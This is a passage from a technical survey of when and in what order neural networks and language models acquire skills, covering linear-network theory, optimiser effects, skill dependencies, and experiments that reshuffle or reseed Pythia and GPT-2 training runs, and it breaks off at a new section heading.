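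The network learns to predict a list of features from an input, such as what an animal can do from which animal it is. Saxe and colleagues start from a table of correlations between inputs and features across the whole data set. They split this table into separate patterns using a standard technique, the singular value decomposition. Each pattern links some inputs to the features that tend to go with them, and its strength s (the singular value) measures how much of the table it accounts for.

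If the starting weights are small and suitably arranged, each pattern develops without affecting the others. Let a be the weight from a pattern's inputs to the hidden layer, and b the weight from the hidden layer to its features. The network has fully learned the pattern when the product u = ab equals s. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error, changes them as follows:

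τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

Here τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, because hardly any error signal gets through a connection that is close to zero. If a and b start out equal, the two equations combine into one:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because s − u is small. In between it is fast, so the curve is S-shaped. The time for u to go from a starting value u₀ to a later value u₁ is

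t = (τ/2s) ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

The logarithm varies little, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Suppose a data set contains one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. With a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 1,000 passes through the data. The table shows how many passes it takes to learn part of each pattern, with a one-layer network starting from zero for comparison.

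| Network and pattern | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, strength 4 | 762 | 1,037 | 1,311 |
| Two layers, strength 1 | 2,355 | 3,453 | 4,552 |
| One layer, either strength | 105 | 693 | 2,303 |

When the two-layer network has learned 90% of the strong pattern, it has learned less than 2% of the weak one. Little then changes for about 1,000 passes. Anyone testing this network would see two stages with a plateau between them, although every pass contained the same data. The one-layer network learns both patterns in parallel. Its curve rises smoothly and looks like a step only on a logarithmic axis, whereas the two-layer curves start out flat even on a linear axis.

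### Broad distinctions and temporary errors

A pattern's strength depends on which features the inputs share as well as how often each input occurs. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) applied the formula to knowledge about living things. In a small example in the same style, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose each appear once per pass. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one feature of its own (flying, swimming, bark and petals, respectively). The strongest pattern, at √7 or about 2.65, covers what all four have in common. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1.

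The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates the two animals from each other, even though all four items appear equally often. Saxe and colleagues derived the same result for data generated from a branching tree of categories, where broader distinctions have larger singular values. Children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

The example also produces an error that appears and then goes away. Before the network can tell the canary from the salmon, it predicts the average of the two for each, which for flying is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The salmon's score for flying starts near 0, rises to about 0.5 and falls back to 0 as the network learns the finer distinction. This resembles a network that produces *came*, then *comed*, then *came* again, but here the training data never change. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false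 beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. They also proved that a one-layer network never makes such errors.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) adds an even earlier step. Many networks have bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to a unit's total whatever the input. Linear networks with these terms necessarily begin by learning the best answer that ignores the input. For a language model, that would be the overall frequency of each token. This might partly explain why Pythia-70M's only article at step 128 was *the*.

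### What the formula leaves out

Each pattern's strength depends on the composition of the whole data set. Adding examples of a pattern generally makes it stronger and makes its stage come earlier, but reshuffling the data has no effect. These stages are therefore composition effects, in the terms used for the past-tense networks.

The theory cannot show that data order is unimportant in a real training run, because Saxe and colleagues' assumptions remove its effect. In the 2013 derivation, every update uses the whole data set. In the 2018 derivation, the examples come in random order, but the learning rate is so low that the network trains on many of them before its weights change appreciably. Language models are trained with much larger steps, each based on one batch.

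The derivation also assumes uncorrelated inputs, but words in a text are correlated. Saxe and colleagues checked some of their simplifications by simulation. With 32 items arranged in a five-level tree, the formula roughly matched both linear networks with random starting weights and a non-linear network, although they warned that the non-linear match probably depends on the task.

### Plateaus in more realistic networks

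The tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones is called simplicity bias. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) lists earlier findings that networks learn linear functions before non-linear ones and slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a single explanation of this bias for several types of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*.

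We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with one position for every possible setting of the weights. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, level at that spot but with lower ground to either side. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle, which produces a plateau in the loss. The two-layer network above is at a saddle when it has learned all of the strong pattern and none of the weak one.

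Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of units a network effectively uses. A unit may be a hidden neuron or, in a transformer (the design behind GPT-2 and Pythia), an attention head, which draws information from other tokens. A wide network behaves like a narrower one if some of its units are zero or duplicate others. Zhang and colleagues prove that a narrow network's best solution is also a resting point in a wider one, usually a saddle. A wide network that starts from small weights can pass close to a series of these saddles, using one or a few more units after each.

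In linear networks, the steps are separate because the patterns in the data differ in strength. Zhang and colleagues found another cause in linear self-attention, a simplified kind of attention, where units come into use one after another because their random starting weights differ. A unit's growth rate depends on the square of its size, roughly as in the equation dv/dt = v², so small early differences become large. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first is 25% larger. At time 99, the first reaches 1 while the second is only 0.038, so the first is now 26 times larger.

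Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving three patterns equal strength. In the linear network, every plateau except the first disappeared. In linear self-attention, the plateaus became shorter but remained. An attention-based model might therefore learn in steps even if no pattern in the data is stronger than another.

If the starting weights also determined which ability came first, different seeds should give different orders. Evanson and colleagues trained 48 models from different starting weights, and the models still learned points of grammar in similar orders, so starting weights can't explain most of that order. They could still affect when each ability appears. In linear self-attention, more attention heads shorten the plateaus, so a stage that follows such a plateau should come earlier in a model with more heads, while a stage caused by data order should not.

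The steps disappear under some conditions. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus and make learning smoother, and networks that use tanh, a common non-linear function, probably do not follow the saddle-to-saddle path in general. The analysis of learning over time covers only two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) extends part of the theory to deep non-linear networks, but only for the escape from the first saddle. Establishing the pattern for a whole training run, especially in deeper networks, remains an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

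*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for transformers, in which attention heads first learn which items are related and only later learn the exact values involved. The paper traces this sequence from toy models to Pythia checkpoints.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from recognisable skills, such as addition or subject-verb agreement, rather than the patterns and units of the accounts so far. They suppose that what a language model learns consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or a basic skill that the model either has or lacks. Some quanta help predict far more tokens than others, and a well-trained model acquires the most useful first.

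They also suppose that the share of predictions that need the k-th most used quantum follows a power law, proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is positive. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, as it was for the two invented skills, the k-th takes k^(α+1) times as long as the first. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum takes about 25 times as long as the first, and the hundredth about 630 times.

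Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. In each, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, hidden among 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent tasks. These drops weren't visible in the average loss over all the tasks, which fell smoothly.

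The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. Even a perfect match would be evidence only of how common the skills are, not of when the model learned them. Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than at one, so if quanta exist, each of these tokens must depend on several. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

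### The optimiser changes the timetable

Whether learning time is inversely proportional to frequency also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam, long the default optimiser, to train a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times.

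A simpler optimiser, SignGD, shows how this can happen. It moves every weight by the same amount and uses the error only to decide the direction. While the network is learning the common task, that task determines the direction for nearly every weight, so the rare task makes little progress. After that, the rare task determines the direction, and the network learns it at full speed. In a simplified mathematical model, Liu and colleagues found that under SignGD the rare task took about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. Under plain gradient descent, the time grew in proportion to 1/frequency, and Adam fell in between. The network still learns common skills first, but the gaps between skills are smaller than the formula k/(fB) suggests. Two skills can also affect each other's timing even if they have nothing in common.

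A different optimiser can reverse the order in which a network finishes learning patterns. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, adjusts each update so that it is equally large in every direction it contains. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon on deep linear networks in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. This version learns all patterns simultaneously and at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first. A pattern of strength s takes time proportional to √s, so a pattern of strength 1 takes half as long as one of strength 4. Plain gradient descent on the same data finishes the stronger pattern first.

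Dragutinović and colleagues saw something similar when they used the full version of Muon to train a non-linear network on handwritten digits. They had added a single bright pixel to each image, whose position revealed the answer. With plain gradient descent, the network relied on the digit's shape for much longer than with Muon before it began using the pixel. So a difference in optimiser could lead two language models to learn skills in different orders, even if their data were identical.

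### Skills that depend on other skills

In the quantization model, skills are independent of one another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a network of dependencies might be more realistic. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, gave one such dependency a precise form. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1 at random, and a network has to predict

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

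The first term is easy to find because x₁ is correlated with the answer by itself. The network can then multiply x₁ by x₂ to get the second term, and multiply that by x₃ to get the third. If the answer were x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single bit or pair of bits would be correlated with it. Abbe and colleagues proved that networks can efficiently learn functions whose complex terms build on simpler ones in this way. Their proof uses an unusual procedure that trains the network layer by layer, but they obtained supporting results with more standard networks and training. This route to the complex term exists only if the simpler terms are in the data too, so even an intrinsic ordering depends partly on data composition.

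Liu and colleagues directly tested a dependency between tasks. Their network received 32 bits and had to learn three equally frequent tasks. The first was to say whether bits 1 and 2 contained an odd number of ones, and the second was to do the same for bits 3 and 4. The third was to do the same for all four bits, which the network could work out from the first two answers. It started to improve on the third task only after mastering the other two.

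That delay alone would not prove a dependency, because a task with four bits is harder than one with two. So Liu and colleagues replaced the third task with an equally hard one on bits 5 to 8, for which the first two answers are useless. The network learned this task much later than the original, so the simpler skills had helped it learn the combined one. In the invented example, the model could not learn skill B at all without skill A, but here the network could in principle learn the combined skill directly, and the simpler skills speed up the learning.

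Dependencies between skills can be hard to guess. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes transformers in which learning the lower digits of a sum depended on learning the higher ones. People usually add in the opposite direction, starting from the units column, because each column may need a carry from the one to its right. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random one, the models failed to learn the lower digits or learned them very late. Error rates for most of these digits stayed near the 90% expected from guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

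A fixed order is also weaker evidence of dependency than it seems. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models and predict that a combined skill should emerge no earlier than its parts. But suppose a combined task has two steps, and the model gets each right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the combined task right 49% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, both steps count as learned and the combined task doesn't, even if practising one step never helped the model learn the other.

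### Predictions for equally common skills

Training on data in which every skill is equally common could in principle distinguish some of these accounts. The table gives their predictions for a shuffled stream.

| Account | How skills affect each other | Order if all are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | Not at all | Stronger patterns still come first |
| Quantization model | Not at all | Equally hard skills come together |
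| Competition under SignGD | A common skill delays a rare one | Equally hard skills come together |
| Dependency | One skill speeds up or enables another | Prerequisites still come first |

If the order disappears, frequency probably caused it. If the order remains, it could be due to dependency, difficulty or the strength of the underlying patterns. Telling these apart requires another control, such as the replacement task in the experiment with bits. Reversing the frequencies, as in the invented example with skills A and B, would also help.

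The test is hard to run on a language model because, as Liu and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide language modelling into skills or how common each skill is. Researchers can equalise the frequencies of only the words or constructions they choose to count, which may leave the underlying patterns unequal. In the example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, each item appears once per pass, yet the strengths of the patterns range from 1 to 2.65.

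## Retraining on reshuffled data

If a stage comes from a particular cluster of text, reshuffling the data should remove the stage or move it far from its original step. Two random positions in a 143,000-step Pythia run are about 48,000 steps apart on average. A stage that depends on the total number of exposures should barely move, as with the invented skills A and B. These predictions differ enough that a handful of runs can distinguish them.

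Researchers usually reshuffle the data by changing the random seed, which also changes the model's starting weights. A stage that appears in all the runs has persisted despite the change of order, but if the runs disagree, either the new order or the new starting weights could be responsible.

### Five shuffles of one web corpus

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each on 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. Each model had its own starting weights and shuffle of the text. Each step used 256 sequences of 128 tokens, and each run lasted a million steps. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at first and 25,000 steps apart by the end.

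They tested every checkpoint on the same million tokens of unseen text, ten from each of 100,000 sequences. They measured surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A token's learning curve is its surprisal at each checkpoint of a run.

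At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were *the*, a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, they repeated short, frequent phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained *of the first*. By step 10,000, they generally completed sentences coherently, but with some repetition.

Chang and colleagues described the early part of this sequence with n-gram models, which predict a token from the n − 1 tokens before it by counting what followed those tokens in the training data. A 1-gram, or unigram, model uses no context, so the probability it gives each token is that token's overall frequency. The language models' surprisals were most similar to the unigram model's at about step 1,000. Their similarity to the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

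At step 1,000, each model had trained on 33 million tokens, or 0.64% of the corpus. If the shuffles were independent, any two models would have had only about 0.64% of that text in common. Yet this was one of the times when their predictions were most alike, and the correlation between any two runs' surprisals stayed above 0.95 from then on. The models had learned from almost entirely different text with the same statistics, so the particular texts that came first can't explain what they learned first.

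The n-gram sequence is less useful for choosing between the remaining explanations. Every occurrence of *in spite of* contains an occurrence of *spite of*, so a run of words is never more common than the shorter runs inside it. If models learn runs of words in order of frequency, they should learn short runs before the longer ones that contain them, whatever the corpus. An intrinsic ordering predicts the same thing, because using four tokens of context is more complex than using one.

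### Sudden changes that every run shares

The average loss in these runs fell smoothly, but the surprisal of individual tokens often did not. For some tokens it dropped suddenly, and for others it rose for a while before falling again. To compare runs, Chang and colleagues fitted a smoothed curve to each token's surprisals and measured the distances between curves. The median token's curve was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, which is all but about 700 of the million test tokens.

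Part of this match must come from the height of the curves. A token that ends at 2 bits in one run will probably end near 2 bits in another, far from a token that ends at 12, even if the two runs learned it at different times. But the timing was also similar across runs. The researchers defined a token's age of acquisition as the point, on a logarithmic scale of steps, at which its curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest value. This age and three other summary measures had correlations between 0.65 and 0.98 across runs, and a token's curves in different runs even had similar peaks and dips.

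Chang and colleagues argue from these shared jumps that some learning depends on earlier learning. The mix of data in a shuffled stream doesn't change, so it can't explain a jump at step t. The batch at step t is also different in every run, so its particular examples can't explain a jump that all the runs share. The researchers conclude that the main remaining explanation is that the models just before step t differ systematically from the models at step 0, and that this difference makes the sudden learning possible.

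The reasoning about the batch is sound, but shared jumps don't establish that one ability depends on another. The two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed learns a pattern slowly, then quickly, without having to learn any other pattern first. The only systematic difference just before the jump is that the relevant weights have grown. Chang and colleagues allow for jumps without such a dependence, writing that the model may only need to reach "some particular state", in which they include the optimiser. If the learning rate follows the same schedule in every run, any jump due to the schedule will come at the same step in all of them.

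Reshuffling is also a weaker test for jumps late in training, because by then the models have all read the same texts. The corpus is enough for only about 156,000 steps (5.1 billion tokens at 32,768 per step), so a run of a million steps goes through it more than six times. At step 50,000, during the first pass, each model has read about a third of the corpus, and two-thirds of what one model has read is new to another. At step 400,000, every model has read every text two or three times. Suppose a fact occurs in only one text, and a model learns it on the third reading. Every run would then learn it between steps 311,000 and 467,000, which is less than 5% of the width of a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 1,000,000. The five curves would seem to drop almost together, even though each drop came from reading that one text.

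This affects only part of the evidence. About two-thirds of the checkpoints fall within the first pass, because they are closer together early on. The development from repeating *the* to writing coherent sentences also happens during that pass. For changes in that period, the shared timing is good evidence that the order of the data didn't cause them.

The argument also applies only to the jumps that the runs share. Curves for frequent tokens varied less from run to run than curves for rare ones. This would be expected if chance differences in data order mattered mainly for rare tokens, but different starting weights might have the same effect, and these five runs cannot separate the two.

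### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) carried out a larger version of the test. It added nine new runs to the original one at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of fifty runs. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, which is about one pass through the Pile, a collection of English text with about 300 billion tokens, so repeated reading is hardly a problem. Each seed set both the starting weights and the data order. The training software shuffles whole documents before it joins them and cuts them into sequences, so a new seed also changes which documents share a sequence.

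On average, runs of the same model size developed similarly, and their accuracy on multiple-choice tests improved most after step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover seven kinds of information, including parts of speech, names and sentiment, from the models' internal activity. The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000, with little variation between seeds. All seven rose over the same period, which is better evidence for one broad phase of learning than for a fixed sequence of separate abilities.

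The runs agreed less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If both models choose each of four options equally often, p_e is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on 62.5% of questions. So two models can improve on the same timetable, reach similar scores and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. The higher agreement at step 1,000 is probably misleading, because the researchers suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at first.

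Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow agreement through training in more detail. They compared the models' whole probability distributions over the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They found four phases:

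| Steps | Predictions of models with different seeds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly uniform over all tokens, with little change |
| 16 to 256 | Rapidly become more alike as all approach unigram frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rapidly become less alike as the models start to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | Slowly become more alike again, except in the smallest models |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models all got better at prediction while becoming less alike. By the end, they agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as *the* and *of*, but their predictions on rare words differed more than before training.

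The runs of Chang and colleagues also agreed most when they were closest to a unigram model, then agreed less, then slowly converged. The same sequence appears with different text and training settings, but its timing differs. The unigram peak came at about step 1,000 in Chang's runs, after 33 million tokens, and at about step 256 in the Pythia runs, after some 540 million. Warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, may explain the difference. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that warm-up may have shaped the early phases they found, since the fastest changes occur during it.

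### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights themselves. At every checkpoint they calculated summary statistics, such as the average size of the weights and how much they varied, and then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. In such a model, a process is always in one of a few unobserved states, each state tends to produce its own range of measurements, and the probability of moving from each state to each other state is fixed. They fitted the model by searching for the states and probabilities that make the observed measurements most likely. Each checkpoint is then assigned a state, and the sequence of states is the run's training map.

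The researchers used five states at every size. Nearly all the runs went through these in sequence without returning to an earlier one, making four transitions. The table shows the average step of each transition and its standard deviation across seeds. For comparison, the last row shows what would happen if each run made its four transitions at random steps.

| Model size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
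|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |
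| Random steps | 28,600 ± 23,400 | 57,200 ± 28,600 | 85,800 ± 28,600 | 114,400 ± 23,400 |

(The text of *PolyPythias* puts the two middle transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but the averages in its own table lie between 18,000 and 73,000.)

At the four smaller sizes, the transitions vary far less than random positions would, so the position of particular texts cannot determine them. At 410 million weights, the first three transitions vary almost as much as random positions would. These figures exclude two abnormal runs, but those runs may still be indirectly responsible for the spread, because the researchers fitted the states to all ten runs and some of the five states may mainly describe the abnormal ones.

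It is doubtful that the regular transitions are stages of learning. The maps describe only a model's weights, not what it can do. A hidden Markov model with five states also tends to divide a smooth change into five stretches. If the average weight grew steadily and at the same rate in every run, the maps would show four transitions at the same times in each run, even though nothing in particular happened at any of them.

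The learning rate could explain some of the timing, because it directly affects how fast the weights change and all the runs used the same kind of schedule, a warm-up followed by a smooth decline. In the models with 160 million weights, all ten seeds made the first transition at step 2,000, about when warm-up ended. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the same training software brought the learning rate to its minimum at around step 115,000. The 160-million-weight models made their last transition at step 100,000, when the rate had fallen about 96% of the way to that minimum. This does not prove a connection, and the smaller models made their first transition well after warm-up. But a transition that follows the learning rate would happen at the same point however the data were shuffled. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the early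 transitions may be too consistent to be informative about when particular abilities form.

The maps are more informative about the two abnormal runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. In both, the loss spiked during training and the test scores dropped. Both runs entered one state too early, skipped the next and later fell back to an earlier state. The maps showed this departure from the usual sequence long before the test scores did, although the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. So a change of seed can occasionally alter the whole course of training. Because the seed sets both data order and starting weights, these runs don't show whether one of them or a particular combination was responsible.

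### Changing the data order alone

EleutherAI released extra versions of the 160-million-weight Pythia model to separate the effects of data order and starting weights. It describes three "data-seed" models as having Pythia's starting weights and new data orders, and three "weight-seed" models as having Pythia's data order and new starting weights. Tang and colleagues needed such models for another study and checked whether this description was accurate.

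At step 0, the weights of the weight-seed models differed from Pythia's. The distance between the two sets of weights was about √2 times the length of either, as expected for two independent random draws, which are nearly perpendicular when there are so many numbers. At step 1, however, all the randomly initialised weights were identical to Pythia's, so something had replaced the original values.

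To confirm that training had continued from the replaced weights, Tang and colleagues examined the model's input table, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary and some spare rows that correspond to no token. The training text never uses the spare rows, so only weight decay changes them. Weight decay is a routine shrinking of all the weights, which shortens a row without changing its direction. In all three weight-seed models, the final spare rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as those at step 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997, so the models had started from Pythia's weights.

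Tang and colleagues used the same table to test whether models shared a data order. A token's row starts to change noticeably only once the token has appeared in the training text. Most of Pythia's vocabulary appears in the first batch, but a few rare tokens take longer, and which ones have not yet appeared at a given step depends on the data order. The researchers compared these sets of unseen tokens using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If tokens a, b, c and d have not yet appeared in one model's training text, and a, b, c and e have not yet appeared in another's, the similarity is 3/5. Two models with the same data order should score 1 at every early checkpoint. The researchers checked the method against the text in Pythia's training stream, and it was accurate with one minor exception.

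This test showed that the data-seed models had new data orders, though not the ones their labels implied. They are still useful for studying data order with the starting weights held fixed. The released weight-seed models shared Pythia's data order as well as its weights, so they cannot show the effect of starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used both sets to examine the two factors separately, and its comparison therefore has the same flaw.

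The mistake produced an unplanned experiment, because the weight-seed models differ from Pythia almost only in the gradient averages stored by the optimiser, Adam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights), and the evidence suggests that these included a first gradient calculated from the discarded weights. By the end of training, this small difference had moved the weight-seed models' weights about as far from Pythia's as a complete reshuffle of the data had moved the data-seed models' weights.

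Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia with its original starting weights, data order and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. By one measure of similarity, the retrained copy was no closer to the original than a model with the same starting weights and a different data order. So the differences between reshuffled models at the end of training may have little to do with what was in the text, since almost any disturbance can produce differences of that size. Similarly, we can't attribute any of the disagreement between Pythia seeds (a kappa of 0.5) to data order without knowing how much two runs with the same order disagree.

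### Final results and learning sequences

That measure of similarity comes from subliminal learning, the main subject of Tang and colleagues' study. In subliminal learning, researchers train one model to favour dogs, for example, and then have it generate text that doesn't mention them, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on that text may start to favour dogs too. This works best when the two models are closely related.

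The weight-seed models were faulty, so the researchers trained two replacements with Pythia's data order and properly different starting weights. They counted how many second models ended up with a stronger preference than any model in a control group. The table gives the share of second models that passed this test, and the median increase in the probability of the preferred animal among the second models that passed.

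| Relation between the two models | Share above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Changing only the data order made a large difference, but models that shared their starting weights were still more similar than models that shared their data order. The third row comes from only two retrained models, which were also trained on different hardware from the others.

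These results are about finished models. A reshuffle can change which solution a model ends up with without changing the sequence of learning. Tang and colleagues also have some evidence about the sequence. In another version of the experiment, the second model learned from the first model's probabilities for each next token instead of from lists of numbers. Models from step 2,000 could pass on a preference but could hardly pick one up, while models from step 4,000 onwards could do both. The researchers compared 33 pairings of models, some of which shared starting weights, data order or training corpus. In every pairing, a model from step 2,000 was better at passing on a preference than at picking one up.

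When the models learned from lists of numbers, transfer stayed weak for much of pretraining and then increased sharply. The timing and size of this increase varied between models. Two retrained copies of Pythia, which had the same starting weights and data order, suggest that data order isn't the only influence on the increase. The copy trained with the original software followed a course similar to the original model's, while the copy trained with newer software showed much less of the late improvement. Tang and colleagues later found that the newer software lowered the learning rate more slowly. If that caused the difference, a change in the learning-rate schedule can greatly weaken a late stage even when the data order is the same.

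### Ten starting points crossed with ten orders

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) separated the two factors more thoroughly, using models small enough to train hundreds of times. Each model, a six-layer transformer, learned from invented statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text never gave the cities' coordinates. After pretraining, they trained each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. Each training example used four cities in the Americas or four cities elsewhere, and they then tested the model on examples that mixed the two groups.

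In 278 runs that differed only in their seeds, the final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. To find out why, Yang and Park took ten seeds and trained 100 models, one for each combination of starting weights and data order. The starting weights of successful seeds did not tend to do better with other data orders. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its starting weights with the other nine orders was −0.12. The correlation between its original score and the average score of its data order with the other nine sets of starting weights was 0.02.

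Yang and Park conclude that success depends on the combination of starting weights and data order. Their grid also fits a simpler explanation, that any change, even a trivial one, randomizes the score again. They trained only one model for each combination, so they could not measure how much the score would vary if they kept both factors the same and changed something trivial. The Pythia results suggest that it might vary a lot. Ten seeds are also very few for estimating a correlation. The 95% intervals run from about −0.70 to 0.55 for starting weights and from about −0.62 to 0.64 for data order, so Yang and Park could have missed a fairly strong effect of either.

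These scores describe how a finished model responds to later training. But Yang and Park also tracked the models' performance on all seven pretraining tasks at 42 checkpoints during pretraining, and the results never separated the seeds that would later succeed from those that would fail.

The runs did seem to learn at different speeds. They first reached a loss of 0.960 at steps ranging from 230,000 to 656,000. Much of that range may come from using a threshold on a nearly flat curve, where a small difference in loss produces a large difference in the number of steps. If the loss falls by only 1% each time the number of steps doubles, a run whose loss is 1% higher than another's will take twice as many steps to reach the threshold.

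### What every shuffle has in common

When models were retrained on reshuffled data, the stages in which they learned broad, frequent abilities did not shift the way they would if data order caused them. This was true of the runs of Chang and colleagues, the Pythia seeds and the 48 models of Evanson and colleagues. The runs differed much more on rare words, single facts and answers to individual questions, and data order may be one of several reasons.

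All these results concern random orders, which resemble one another closely. In the invented example, skill B occurs in 0.1% of sequences. In a run of 60,000 steps, a random shuffle puts an average of 6,144 of those sequences in the first tenth of training, with a standard deviation of about 74. A shuffle with even 10% more than the average would be more than eight standard deviations out, so nobody will ever see one by chance. Reordering the same data to put every B sequence first brought the acquisition time down from step 48,800 to step 49, but no realistic number of random shuffles will produce an order close to that one. Agreement between shuffles therefore shows that accidental differences in order have little effect on common skills, but not how large an effect a deliberate order could have.

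Reshuffling usually also leaves the training settings and the composition of the data unchanged. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, the models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and a token's frequency and its 5-gram probability were by far the best predictors of early and stable learning. Both were identical in all five runs, because all five used the same text. The agreement between runs therefore does not show whether the order of acquisition came from frequency or from the abilities themselves. More shuffles of the same text would not settle this, because the frequencies would not change.

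## Training on deliberately sorted data

Researchers have to sort the data themselves to find out what an extreme data order would do. Elman (1993), who was interested in how children learn grammar when adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong, trained small recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, on sentences that became more complex over several phases. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), the idea behind this "starting small" is that a beginner can learn misleading shortcuts from complex sentences, while simple ones lead it to learn in a way that generalises.

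Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, did not find the benefit. Their networks did better when trained on complex sentences from the start, and Rohde and Plaut suspected that earlier experimenters had stopped training such networks too soon. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a language model on text limited to the 5,000 most common words, then the 10,000 most common, and so on. This model was at first behind one trained on randomly sampled text but eventually reached a lower loss, so stopping early would have hidden the benefit of the curriculum.

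These researchers wanted to know which order produces the better model, not whether order changes the sequence in which a model learns its skills.

### One corpus in four orders

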